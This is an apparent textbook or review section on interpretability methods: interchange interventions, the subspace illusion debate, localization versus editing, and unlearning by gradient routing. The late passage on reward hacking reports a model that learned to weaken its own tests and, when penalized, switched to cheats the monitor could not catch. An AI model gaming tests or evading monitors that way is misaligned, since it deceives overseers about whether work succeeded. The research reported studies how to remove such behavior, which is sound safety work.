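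Scrubbing thus tests whether differences that should be irrelevant affect the network's behavior, and an interchange tests whether changing the variable has the predicted effect. A component that carries nothing would pass the Istanbul swap, even if it had been mistaken for the one that carries *D*. Step 4 can expose this mistake, because whatever actually carries *D* then gets its value from a random prompt and deference becomes erratic.

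Scrubbing is more lenient than interchange tests in two ways. A hypothesis under which every detail of every activation matters always passes, because it allows no replacements. Scrubbing also compares averages, so errors on different prompts can cancel. But it is stricter when a component affects the output by two routes. The experimenter makes a copy of the component for each route, and the copies can take their values from different inputs. This tests mixtures that interchanges in the original network can't create, though the number of copies can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

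Mixing inputs produces unnatural states in two steps. Copying *D* from the Australian run into the Canadian run combines a decision to defer with a user who made only a mild suggestion. Each activation occurs in an ordinary run, but the two may never occur together. A later component that reads both can then take a value that no prompt would give it.

Some unnatural states are unavoidable. If insistence always determines *D*, an experimenter must separate the two to test the effect of *D* alone, and a rule against all unnatural states would prohibit the experiment. The risk is that the network responds to the new combination through mechanisms it doesn't use on real text.

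### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed how this can happen when researchers swap a single direction. The argument can be made with two coordinates. Coordinate *a* tracks the variable, but no later part of the network uses it. Coordinate *b* drives the output, but it is 0 on every input. Neither carries the behavior in normal operation, and swapping either one alone doesn't change the output.

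Now let the source be (1, 0) and the base (0, 0), and swap along the diagonal *v* = (1, 1)/√2. The source's position on the diagonal is 1/√2 and the base's is 0, so:

new state = (0, 0) + (1/√2 − 0) × (1, 1)/√2 = (1/2, 1/2)

The interchange has moved coordinate *b* from 0 to 1/2, which changes the output, even though the inputs differ in *a* and not in *b*. An interchange along *b* alone would do nothing because *b* is constant, but when the direction also includes *a*, the difference in *a* changes *b*. Swapping the whole state reveals the problem, because it gives (1, 0), where *b* is still 0 and the output stays the same.

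Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 small, using sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a direction that records which name comes first. They searched both a feed-forward block that earlier research had found unimportant for the task and the residual stream just after it. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed, on names and sentence templates that the search had not used. A value above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average after the swap.

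| What the experimenter swaps | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The entire state | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP block has 3,072 neurons but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its activation space have no effect on later layers. Most of the effect of patching along the learned direction depended on its component in those dimensions. For the direction learned in the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues removed the component that the three main name-copying heads could not use, and this made little difference.

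They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random ones, so the direction depends little on what the block learned. They expect similar directions in most feed-forward blocks between a component that writes a variable into the residual stream and one that reads it.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend DAS, which their group developed. They object that the test of removing the unread part also rejects good directions. Their example is a toy network that Makelov and colleagues had used. On input *x*, its three hidden units hold (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the output equals *x*. The third unit seems to be the true carrier of *x*.

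But the later weights read the direction (0, 2, 1), which is not the third unit's direction. Removing the part of the third unit's direction that those weights don't read leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap along this remaining direction has only 20% of the original effect. If the base is 1 and the source is 5, the full swap gives an output of 5 and the reduced swap gives 1.8, so by this test the third unit would be an illusion too.

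Wu and colleagues also dispute the experiments. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) in the feed-forward block was only 4.2%, which they regard as a failure to find anything. A change in preference can look large while the answer stays the same, as when the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%. In a second experiment, on facts such as the Eiffel Tower's location, Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction only had to reproduce the source's answer. Wu and colleagues conclude that the phenomenon is a fact about the geometry of representations and that "illusion" is the wrong word.

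The objection is right about the test. An effect that shrinks when the unread part is removed is a warning, not proof that the direction is spurious. But the objection does not affect the other evidence, which is that swapping the entire block did slightly worse than swapping nothing and that a block with random weights worked as well. A researcher who relied on IIA would have seen a low score and avoided the mistake, but one who measured preferences would have credited the block with almost half of the effect.

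Swapping the whole component also has a weakness, because the result depends on which units the component includes. In the toy network, swapping along the diagonal of the first two units makes the output equal the source's. If the component consists of only those two units, swapping all of it doesn't change the output, so the diagonal fails the test. If the component also includes the third unit, swapping all of it gives the source's output, so the diagonal passes. Makelov and colleagues accept that the result depends on where researchers draw the boundaries between components, but defend the usual boundaries on the grounds that attention heads and feed-forward blocks do different kinds of work.

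The two groups agree about where the variable is. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, IIA was 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the feed-forward block. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) then published a shorter version of the original paper with Geiger, who co-wrote the reply. This version adds that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset.

The remaining dispute is mostly about terminology. A direction that works through a dormant pathway shows something the network could do, but it isn't evidence of how the network normally produces the behavior, which is what most localization claims are about. Lin and Liu list the absence of dormant parallel circuits as one of the assumptions behind activation patching.

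### How much of the effect comes from the search

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain when a part of a state can have a larger effect than the whole. Let Δ be the change from the base's state to the source's, and let *w* be the direction to which the output is most sensitive, scaled by how sensitive it is. For small changes, swapping along a direction *d* of length 1 has this effect:

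effect = (*d* · Δ) × (*d* · *w*)

If we swap along each direction *d* in a complete set of perpendicular directions, one at a time, the effects add up to the effect of swapping the whole state. In the example with *a* and *b*, Δ is (1, 0) and *w* is (0, 1). The diagonal (1, 1)/√2 has an effect of +1/2 and the other diagonal, (1, −1)/√2, has an effect of −1/2, so the total is 0. Swapping along one direction can have a larger effect than swapping the whole state only if the combined effect of the other directions has the opposite sign.

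DAS usually rewards a larger effect, which favors directions lying between Δ and *w*. If the angle between these two is θ and all pairs of inputs share the same two directions, the largest possible effect of one direction is:

(effect of swapping the whole state) × ½ × (1 + 1/cos θ)

This is 1.5 times the whole effect at 60 degrees and about 3.4 times at 80 degrees, even if the network has nothing special along that direction.

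Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this account on 90 tasks and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They measured effects at the last state before the output, where swapping the whole state has exactly the same effect as changing the entire input. On movie reviews, swapping only the direction that DAS learned had 2.0 to 4.8 times that effect in six small models. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained DAS to match the effect of changing the input instead of maximizing the probability of the source's answer. Deeper inside the networks, ordinary DAS had a larger effect than swapping the whole state at most sites, including some where swapping the whole state had no significant effect.

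By this standard, even the successful direction in GPT-2's residual stream had a somewhat inflated score, at 140.7% against 123.6% for the whole stream. But a direction that scores higher than the whole state is suspicious only when the predicted answer is the source input's own answer. When the predicted answer differs from both original answers, as in the "Toronto" test for *D*, a good direction should score higher than the whole state.

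### How far interventions push activations

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, measured how far three methods shift activations from natural ones: adding a difference of averages, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and DAS. They used earth mover's distance, the least movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. For all three methods, the distance between altered and natural activations was larger than the baseline, which compared natural activations with themselves.

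Swapping coordinates between natural states can produce a state the network never reaches. If natural states fill a disc of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the center. Grant and colleagues prove that enough swaps will produce states outside almost any shape except a box aligned with the coordinate axes.

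Moving activations outside their natural range can be harmless. The direction of the shift may have no effect on later layers, or those layers may depend only on whether a number is positive, not on its exact size. Whether the shift is harmless also depends on the claim being tested, since a shift that doesn't change the final output can still invalidate a conclusion about a layer in between.

Grant and colleagues built a small network to show a harmful case. It receives four numbers, *h*1 to *h*4, and computes three units, replacing any negative result with 0:

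unit 1 = 0.75 × *h*1 + 0.25 × *h*2 + 0.5 × *h*4 − 0.5

unit 2 = *h*2 − 0.5

unit 3 = *h*1 + *h*2 − *h*3 − *h*4

The network answers "A" if its units add up to more than 0. Each class has two natural states, and the difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
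| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B plus the difference: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B plus the difference: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Steering succeeds on both B states, so you can't tell from the outputs alone that it works through a different unit in each. On the first, it works entirely through unit 3, which is inactive in every natural state. On the second, it works through unit 1, which the network does use to recognize A.

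The average of the two A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). All three units are 0 there, so the network doesn't classify the average as A. Replacing an activation with a class average can therefore fail to produce that class, even when the activation encodes it.

An unnatural state can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, the first steered state produces a third answer, C, when a separate context signal is above 0.75. In natural states, a signal below 1 never produces C. An experimenter who tested only signals of 0.75 or less would miss this effect.

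Grant and colleagues add a penalty during DAS training to reduce divergence. The penalty grows with the distance between the altered state and the average of natural states that have the intended variable values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering IIA. In an artificial task with ten classes, training on a version of the penalty alone gave an earth mover's distance of 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS, and IIA was above 99% with both.

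The benefit appeared when the researchers learned an alignment on some classes and tested it on others. Divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in IIA on the new classes, and higher divergence predicted lower IIA. This is good evidence that divergence can matter even when IIA on familiar data looks perfect, but it comes from small networks with only two meaningful dimensions. The penalty also pulls activations toward an average, and the example with four numbers shows that an average may itself be unnatural. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that reducing the distance lowers the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't eliminate it.

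### Checks for a claim of localization

A researcher who claims that a component produces a behavior in normal operation can check for these problems in several ways.

1. Try several replacement values, including values from real prompts, and report what happens both where the behavior normally occurs and where it doesn't.
2. Compare a learned direction with the whole component. If the predicted answer is the source's own and the direction has a much larger effect than the whole, train it again to match the effect of changing the input.
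3. Split the direction into the part that later components read and the part they ignore, and swap each separately. If the effect needs both, look for a dormant pathway. The third unit in the toy network shows that this check can raise false alarms, so a failure calls for more tests.
4. Repeat the search after giving the component random weights, which should make it fail.
5. Use matched random controls. In *Thought Anchors* (2025), the experimenters ablated 128 to 512 attention heads and compared them with equal numbers of random heads from the same layers, since heads in late layers might matter more whatever their function. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, the selected heads' advantage over random ones was only weakly distinguishable from chance (p = 0.078), and weaker still in a rerun (p = 0.274).
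6. Measure how far the intervention moves activations from their natural range, and repeat it in the contexts where the claim has to hold, since a hidden effect may appear only in some of them.

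## Whether a located behavior can be removed

A developer who wants to remove deference from a network permanently may not get the best result by editing the component where it was located. Early methods for editing models assumed that the best place to change something in a network is where the network stores it. Experiments on factual knowledge were the first to cast doubt on this assumption.

### Stored in one layer, edited in another

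Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the assumption on 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of denoising. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the vectors for the landmark's name lowers this to 0.001. The experimenter then restores the original activations of a few neighboring feed-forward blocks and measures how much of the probability returns:

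tracing effect = (restored probability − noised probability) / (original probability − noised probability)

Next, they overwrote each fact with a false one using ROME, a method that makes a small change to one weight matrix in one layer. They scored each edit by how much it raised the false answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible increase. If the assumption were right, edits would score highest in layers with a large tracing effect.

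At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, the correlation between tracing effect and edit score was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain, which makes those two percentages less striking. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these combinations of method and task, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

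Their explanation is that each layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit in one layer can override what several others contribute. As they put it, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Tracing finds where a network carries information about a fact, which may not be where an edit has the most effect. Tracing also tests only sufficiency, so a large tracing effect does not imply that the rest of the network is irrelevant.

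### The same problem with a behavior

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied truthfulness on questions that people often get wrong. They first replicated an earlier method, which trains a probe on each of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B and selects the 16 that best distinguish true answers from false ones. Steering those 16 heads made the model more truthful, while steering 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. This looked like strong evidence that truthfulness was localized to the selected heads.

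The advantage largely disappeared when Wang and Veitch looked for the best possible edit at each set of heads. They trained the model to prefer truthful answers while changing only what the heads in that set contribute. Random heads were then often as effective as the selected ones, and about as effective as training without that restriction. Five of the 24 random heads they tried singly worked just as well, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

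A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the behavior was there beforehand. This experiment added truthfulness, so location may still be useful for removing a behavior. Training can add a new behavior in many places, but deleting a component removes a behavior only if the behavior depends on that component.

### Editing the source of a fact

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) attribute the problem to how researchers had located facts. Methods that measure effects on the output tend to pick out components that turn a retrieved fact into an answer. Guo and colleagues instead looked for the layers that retrieve the fact. Using a set of 1,567 athletes, they trained probes to predict each athlete's sport from the activations at each layer, then chose the feed-forward blocks where the probes' accuracy rose most steeply.

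They then trained three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, changing only the retrieval blocks. For comparison, they also trained components chosen by causal tracing and the whole model. When the question became multiple choice, edits to the retrieval blocks carried over far better than the others. They also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Models edited using causal tracing recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten information, compared with about 20% for those edited in the retrieval blocks.

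A simplified model shows why the location could matter this much. Suppose the strength of the right answer for athlete *i* is:

answer strength = *u*(*i*) × *w*

Here *u*(*i*) retrieves athlete *i*'s sport, and *w* is a shared step that turns any retrieved sport into an answer. Setting either *w* or every *u*(*i*) to 0 removes every answer, so the two edits look identical until someone retrains the model. If the developer set *w* to 0, retraining on half the athletes restores *w*, which also brings back the answers for the other half. If the developer set the *u*(*i*) values to 0 instead, retraining restores only the values for athletes in the retraining set.

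The results support using location to guide edits, though not in every case. When the researchers changed the sport of every basketball player at once, or every player of another sport, most choices of which components to edit worked about equally well. They excluded this task from the relearning test because a model that relearns the sport of half the basketball players could reasonably extend it to the rest.

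Deference raises the same difficulty because a decision to defer is shared across topics, so it resembles *w* more than the separate *u* values. A model retrained to defer about geography might start deferring about medicine even if no trace of the old behavior remained. A fairer test is whether the model relearns deference faster than a model that never deferred learns it.

### From activations to weights

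An interchange intervention changes one run of the network, whereas removal changes the weights and therefore every later run. Some ablations translate exactly into a change of weights. If a block adds *Wx* to the residual stream and *v* is a direction of length 1, the developer can delete *v* from everything the block writes by replacing *W* with:

new *W* = *W* − *v*(*v*ᵀ*W*)

The value that an interchange intervention inserts depends on the source input, so no single fixed edit is equivalent to it. Suppose copying *D*, the decision whether to defer, from a run without deference reliably stops the model from deferring. To remove deference permanently, the developer needs a change that sets *D* to "do not defer" on every future prompt. Replacing the activations that encode *D* with zero or an average may not do this.

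The tests also cover only the prompts that someone chose. Joshi and colleagues warn that an ablation can suppress a behavior on a test set while the same circuit proves brittle on different data. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* describes its ablations as a way to find a capability, not a reliable way to remove it.

Removal needs evidence of three things, and a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) establishes none of them:

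- Joint necessity: once the edit is in place, no other route produces the behavior, including backup routes and routes that only unusual prompts activate.
- Specificity: the edit leaves other behaviors intact.
- Resistance to relearning: further training does not restore the behavior much faster than it would teach it to a model that had never learned it.

How much an edit harms other behaviors depends on the network as well as on the edit. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and three unlearning algorithms fixed and varied only the model. For the same amount of forgetting, models with more disentangled representations consistently lost less of what they were meant to keep.

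Further training can also move a behavior. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) reports that circuits in feed-forward blocks resist such movement, and proposes that this is why localization seems to help with unlearning facts, which depend mostly on those blocks. If so, localization may not help with removing behaviors that depend mainly on attention heads.

Measuring how much accurate localization helps requires a model in which the true location is known. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) made such models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They trained the models on personal details of fictional people, divided into six groups, and let each group's details update only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. They then scored how accurately unlearning methods changed the right weights, with 0.5 being chance and 1 being perfect.

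On email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, while a method that used edit locations supplied by the researchers scored 0.915. The existing method still suppressed the addresses almost as well. After the researchers fine-tuned the edited models on other people's details, those edited at the supplied locations leaked the fewest email addresses, but the two methods prevented leaks of phone and license numbers about equally well. Precise localization therefore seems to help removal last, but it is not always necessary. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary models may not store memories so locally, and suggest confining sensitive information to chosen weights during training.

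### Training a network to match a causal model

Interchange intervention training, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022, lets a developer choose the location in advance. The developer writes down a causal model and chooses the network component that should carry each variable. Each round of training makes the same swap in the causal model and in the network, then adjusts the network's weights to bring its output closer to the causal model's. Distributed alignment search (DAS) also makes these paired swaps, but it keeps the weights fixed and looks for directions that match the causal model.

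Weights before the chosen component receive two adjustments, through the base run and the source run, because both runs helped produce the output. The network is also trained on its ordinary task. If the error reaches zero on every possible swap, the causal model is guaranteed to be an abstraction of the network.

In one experiment, each image contained four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit determined which of the other three was the answer. In the test images, digits appeared in positions where they had never appeared in training. An ordinary network got 0% of these images right and had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 20.6%. Interchange intervention training raised accuracy on the test images to 93.9% and IIA to 94.9%.

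Extra training data made by recombining quarters of the images did nearly as well, with 90.9% accuracy and an IIA of 92.0%. But when Geiger and colleagues trained BERT to judge the logical relation between two sentences, recombined data gave perfect accuracy with a very low IIA. With interchange intervention training, both were close to 100%.

These networks meet the criterion of the causal abstraction view, at least approximately. That does not make the variable removable, as the small AND network with an initial IIA of 81.25% shows. After one training step its IIA was 100%, and its neurons were:

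neuron 1 = 0.5012 × (input 1) + 0.05 × (input 2)

neuron 2 = 0.05 × (input 1) + 0.5512 × (input 2)

The network outputs true if 1.0231 × (neuron 1) + 1.0256 × (neuron 2) is above 0.9488. Neuron 1 passes every interchange test as the location of the first input, and deleting it makes the output false every time. But neuron 2 still contains a trace of that input. Its value is 0.60 when both inputs are true and 0.55 when only the second is. Changing only the threshold, from 0.9488 to 0.59, therefore restores perfect performance without neuron 1.

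Interchange intervention training discourages any second route through the network that would change the output when activations are swapped, but a trace too weak to change the output can remain. Geiger and colleagues tested whether networks match causal models and generalize, not whether deleting a component permanently removes a behavior.

### Routing what a network learns

Gradient routing is designed more directly for removal. During training, a network's gradients indicate how to change each weight to reduce the error on an example. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) multiply some of these gradients by a mask that depends on the example, usually 1 to let a gradient through and 0 to block it, so that only a chosen region of the network learns from that example. The mask doesn't change the network's output on the example. After training, the developer deletes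 the region.

They first tried this on a small model trained on children's stories, to remove its ability to write about forests and trees. They added neurons to certain layers, routed selected words from labeled forest stories to those neurons, deleted the neurons after training, and briefly retrained the model on other stories to repair the damage. When some forest stories had no label, this removed more of the ability than training a new model without the labeled stories, even after retraining on 64 forest stories. When all forest stories were labeled, leaving them out of training was the most robust method.

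Cloud and colleagues attribute the advantage to an effect they call absorption. Once the added neurons help predict labeled forest stories, they also help predict unlabeled ones. This leaves less error for the rest of the network to correct, so the rest learns less about forests. Absorption matters for joint necessity because the added neurons can take up learning from examples that nobody labeled.

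A larger experiment shows how poor specificity can be before repair. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words and word fragments related to virology to a small set of neurons. Deleting those neurons raised the loss (a measure of prediction error) by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. After the team repaired the model with web text and then retrained it on two virology texts, the loss was still 0.18 higher on virology texts but only 0.03 higher on web text. The removal was then specific, and some of it had survived a mild attempt at relearning.

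They also separated two behaviors in an agent that moves around a grid containing a diamond and a ghost. The agent had a module for each behavior and a gate that combined the modules. In the few episodes where the trainers could see which square the agent had reached, only the matching module learned from the result. With labels for 5% of squares, the diamond module alone performed about as well as other methods with six times as many labels. An agent trained with ordinary rewards and penalties learned to avoid ghosts only when the trainers could see them. The grid results show control and some specificity, but they measure how well the agent navigates, not how quickly a removed behavior would return.

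### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), a project from Anthropic and its fellows program, changed the method to reduce both the damage and the leakage. Its version, selective gradient masking, dedicates some neurons and attention heads in every layer to the unwanted subject. For text on that subject, it computes all the gradients normally, then discards those for the other weights. The table shows how it treats each kind of text when the subject is biology.

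| Text | Computing the output | Updating the weights | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled as biology | Normal | Discard gradients for all other weights | Dedicated weights |
| Labeled as other subjects | Set dedicated weights to zero | Normal | All other weights |
| Unlabeled | Normal | Normal | All weights |

The second row prepares the network to work without the dedicated weights, which the developer sets to zero permanently at the end.

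The researchers measured how much Spanish leaked into the other weights of a model trained on English and Spanish stories. When a fifth of the Spanish text was unlabeled, the final model learned as much from 144 million unlabeled tokens as an ordinary model would from about 965,000, a leakage of less than 1%. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

They then removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia and measured how many steps of fine-tuning brought it back to the level of an ordinary model. It took only 50 steps after a standard unlearning method was applied to the trained model. With selective gradient masking it took 350, the same as for a model trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. A model trained on everything except the biology articles took 325. Resistance to relearning has to be judged against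 models like these last two, which had seen little biology, and the masked model was about as hard to reteach as they were.

Specificity was good. At any given level of general performance, the masked model had less knowledge of biology than the models trained on filtered data, but it needed about 5 to 6% more computation than ordinary training to reach that level. Shilov and colleagues caution that their models were small and that loss may not reflect what a model can do in practice. They also expect that someone could supply the missing knowledge in a prompt, which deleting weights cannot prevent.

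### Removing a learned behavior

Most of these experiments removed knowledge, but Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied routing to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its developers did not intend. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on arithmetic puzzles. The model had to return a solution and the code that tests it, so it could cheat by weakening the test. An automatic monitor caught the crudest cheat, a test that always passes, but none of the subtler ones.

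The researchers added two sets of neurons, "forget" and "retain", to every feed-forward block. Attempts that the monitor flagged updated only the forget set, and all other attempts updated both. The researchers also trained the retain set by itself on programming problems with no opportunity to cheat. Before deletion, the model used the crude cheat on up to 38% of attempts. Deleting the forget set reduced cheating of every kind to nearly zero, and the model still solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training.

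Two comparisons make this convincing. When Ward and colleagues updated both sets on every attempt and then deleted the same neurons, the model still cheated about 22% of the time, so the deletion worked because of the routing. When they penalized flagged attempts instead, the model stopped using the crude cheat, but on about 26% of attempts it used one that the monitor could not detect.

In this setting, the forget set was necessary for the cheating the model had learned, and deleting it was specific enough to preserve the gains on the task. The subtler cheats did not emerge during training, so the experiment could not test whether the deletion would remove them once learned. The results also do not show how quickly further training would restore the cheating. The experiment did not test a causal model, so it leaves open whether the deleted neurons encoded a decision to cheat or the skills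 needed to do it.

To build in a location for a behavior, a developer has to anticipate the behavior and label some examples of it. The developer also has to choose how strictly to separate the parts. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends routing to several removable modules, one for each capability. Letting a module's training data also update the shared core makes the model better at that capability, but leaves more of it behind when the module is removed. If a model has already learned to defer, routing can't locate that behavior, so the developer still has to test the model to find every pathway that produces it.
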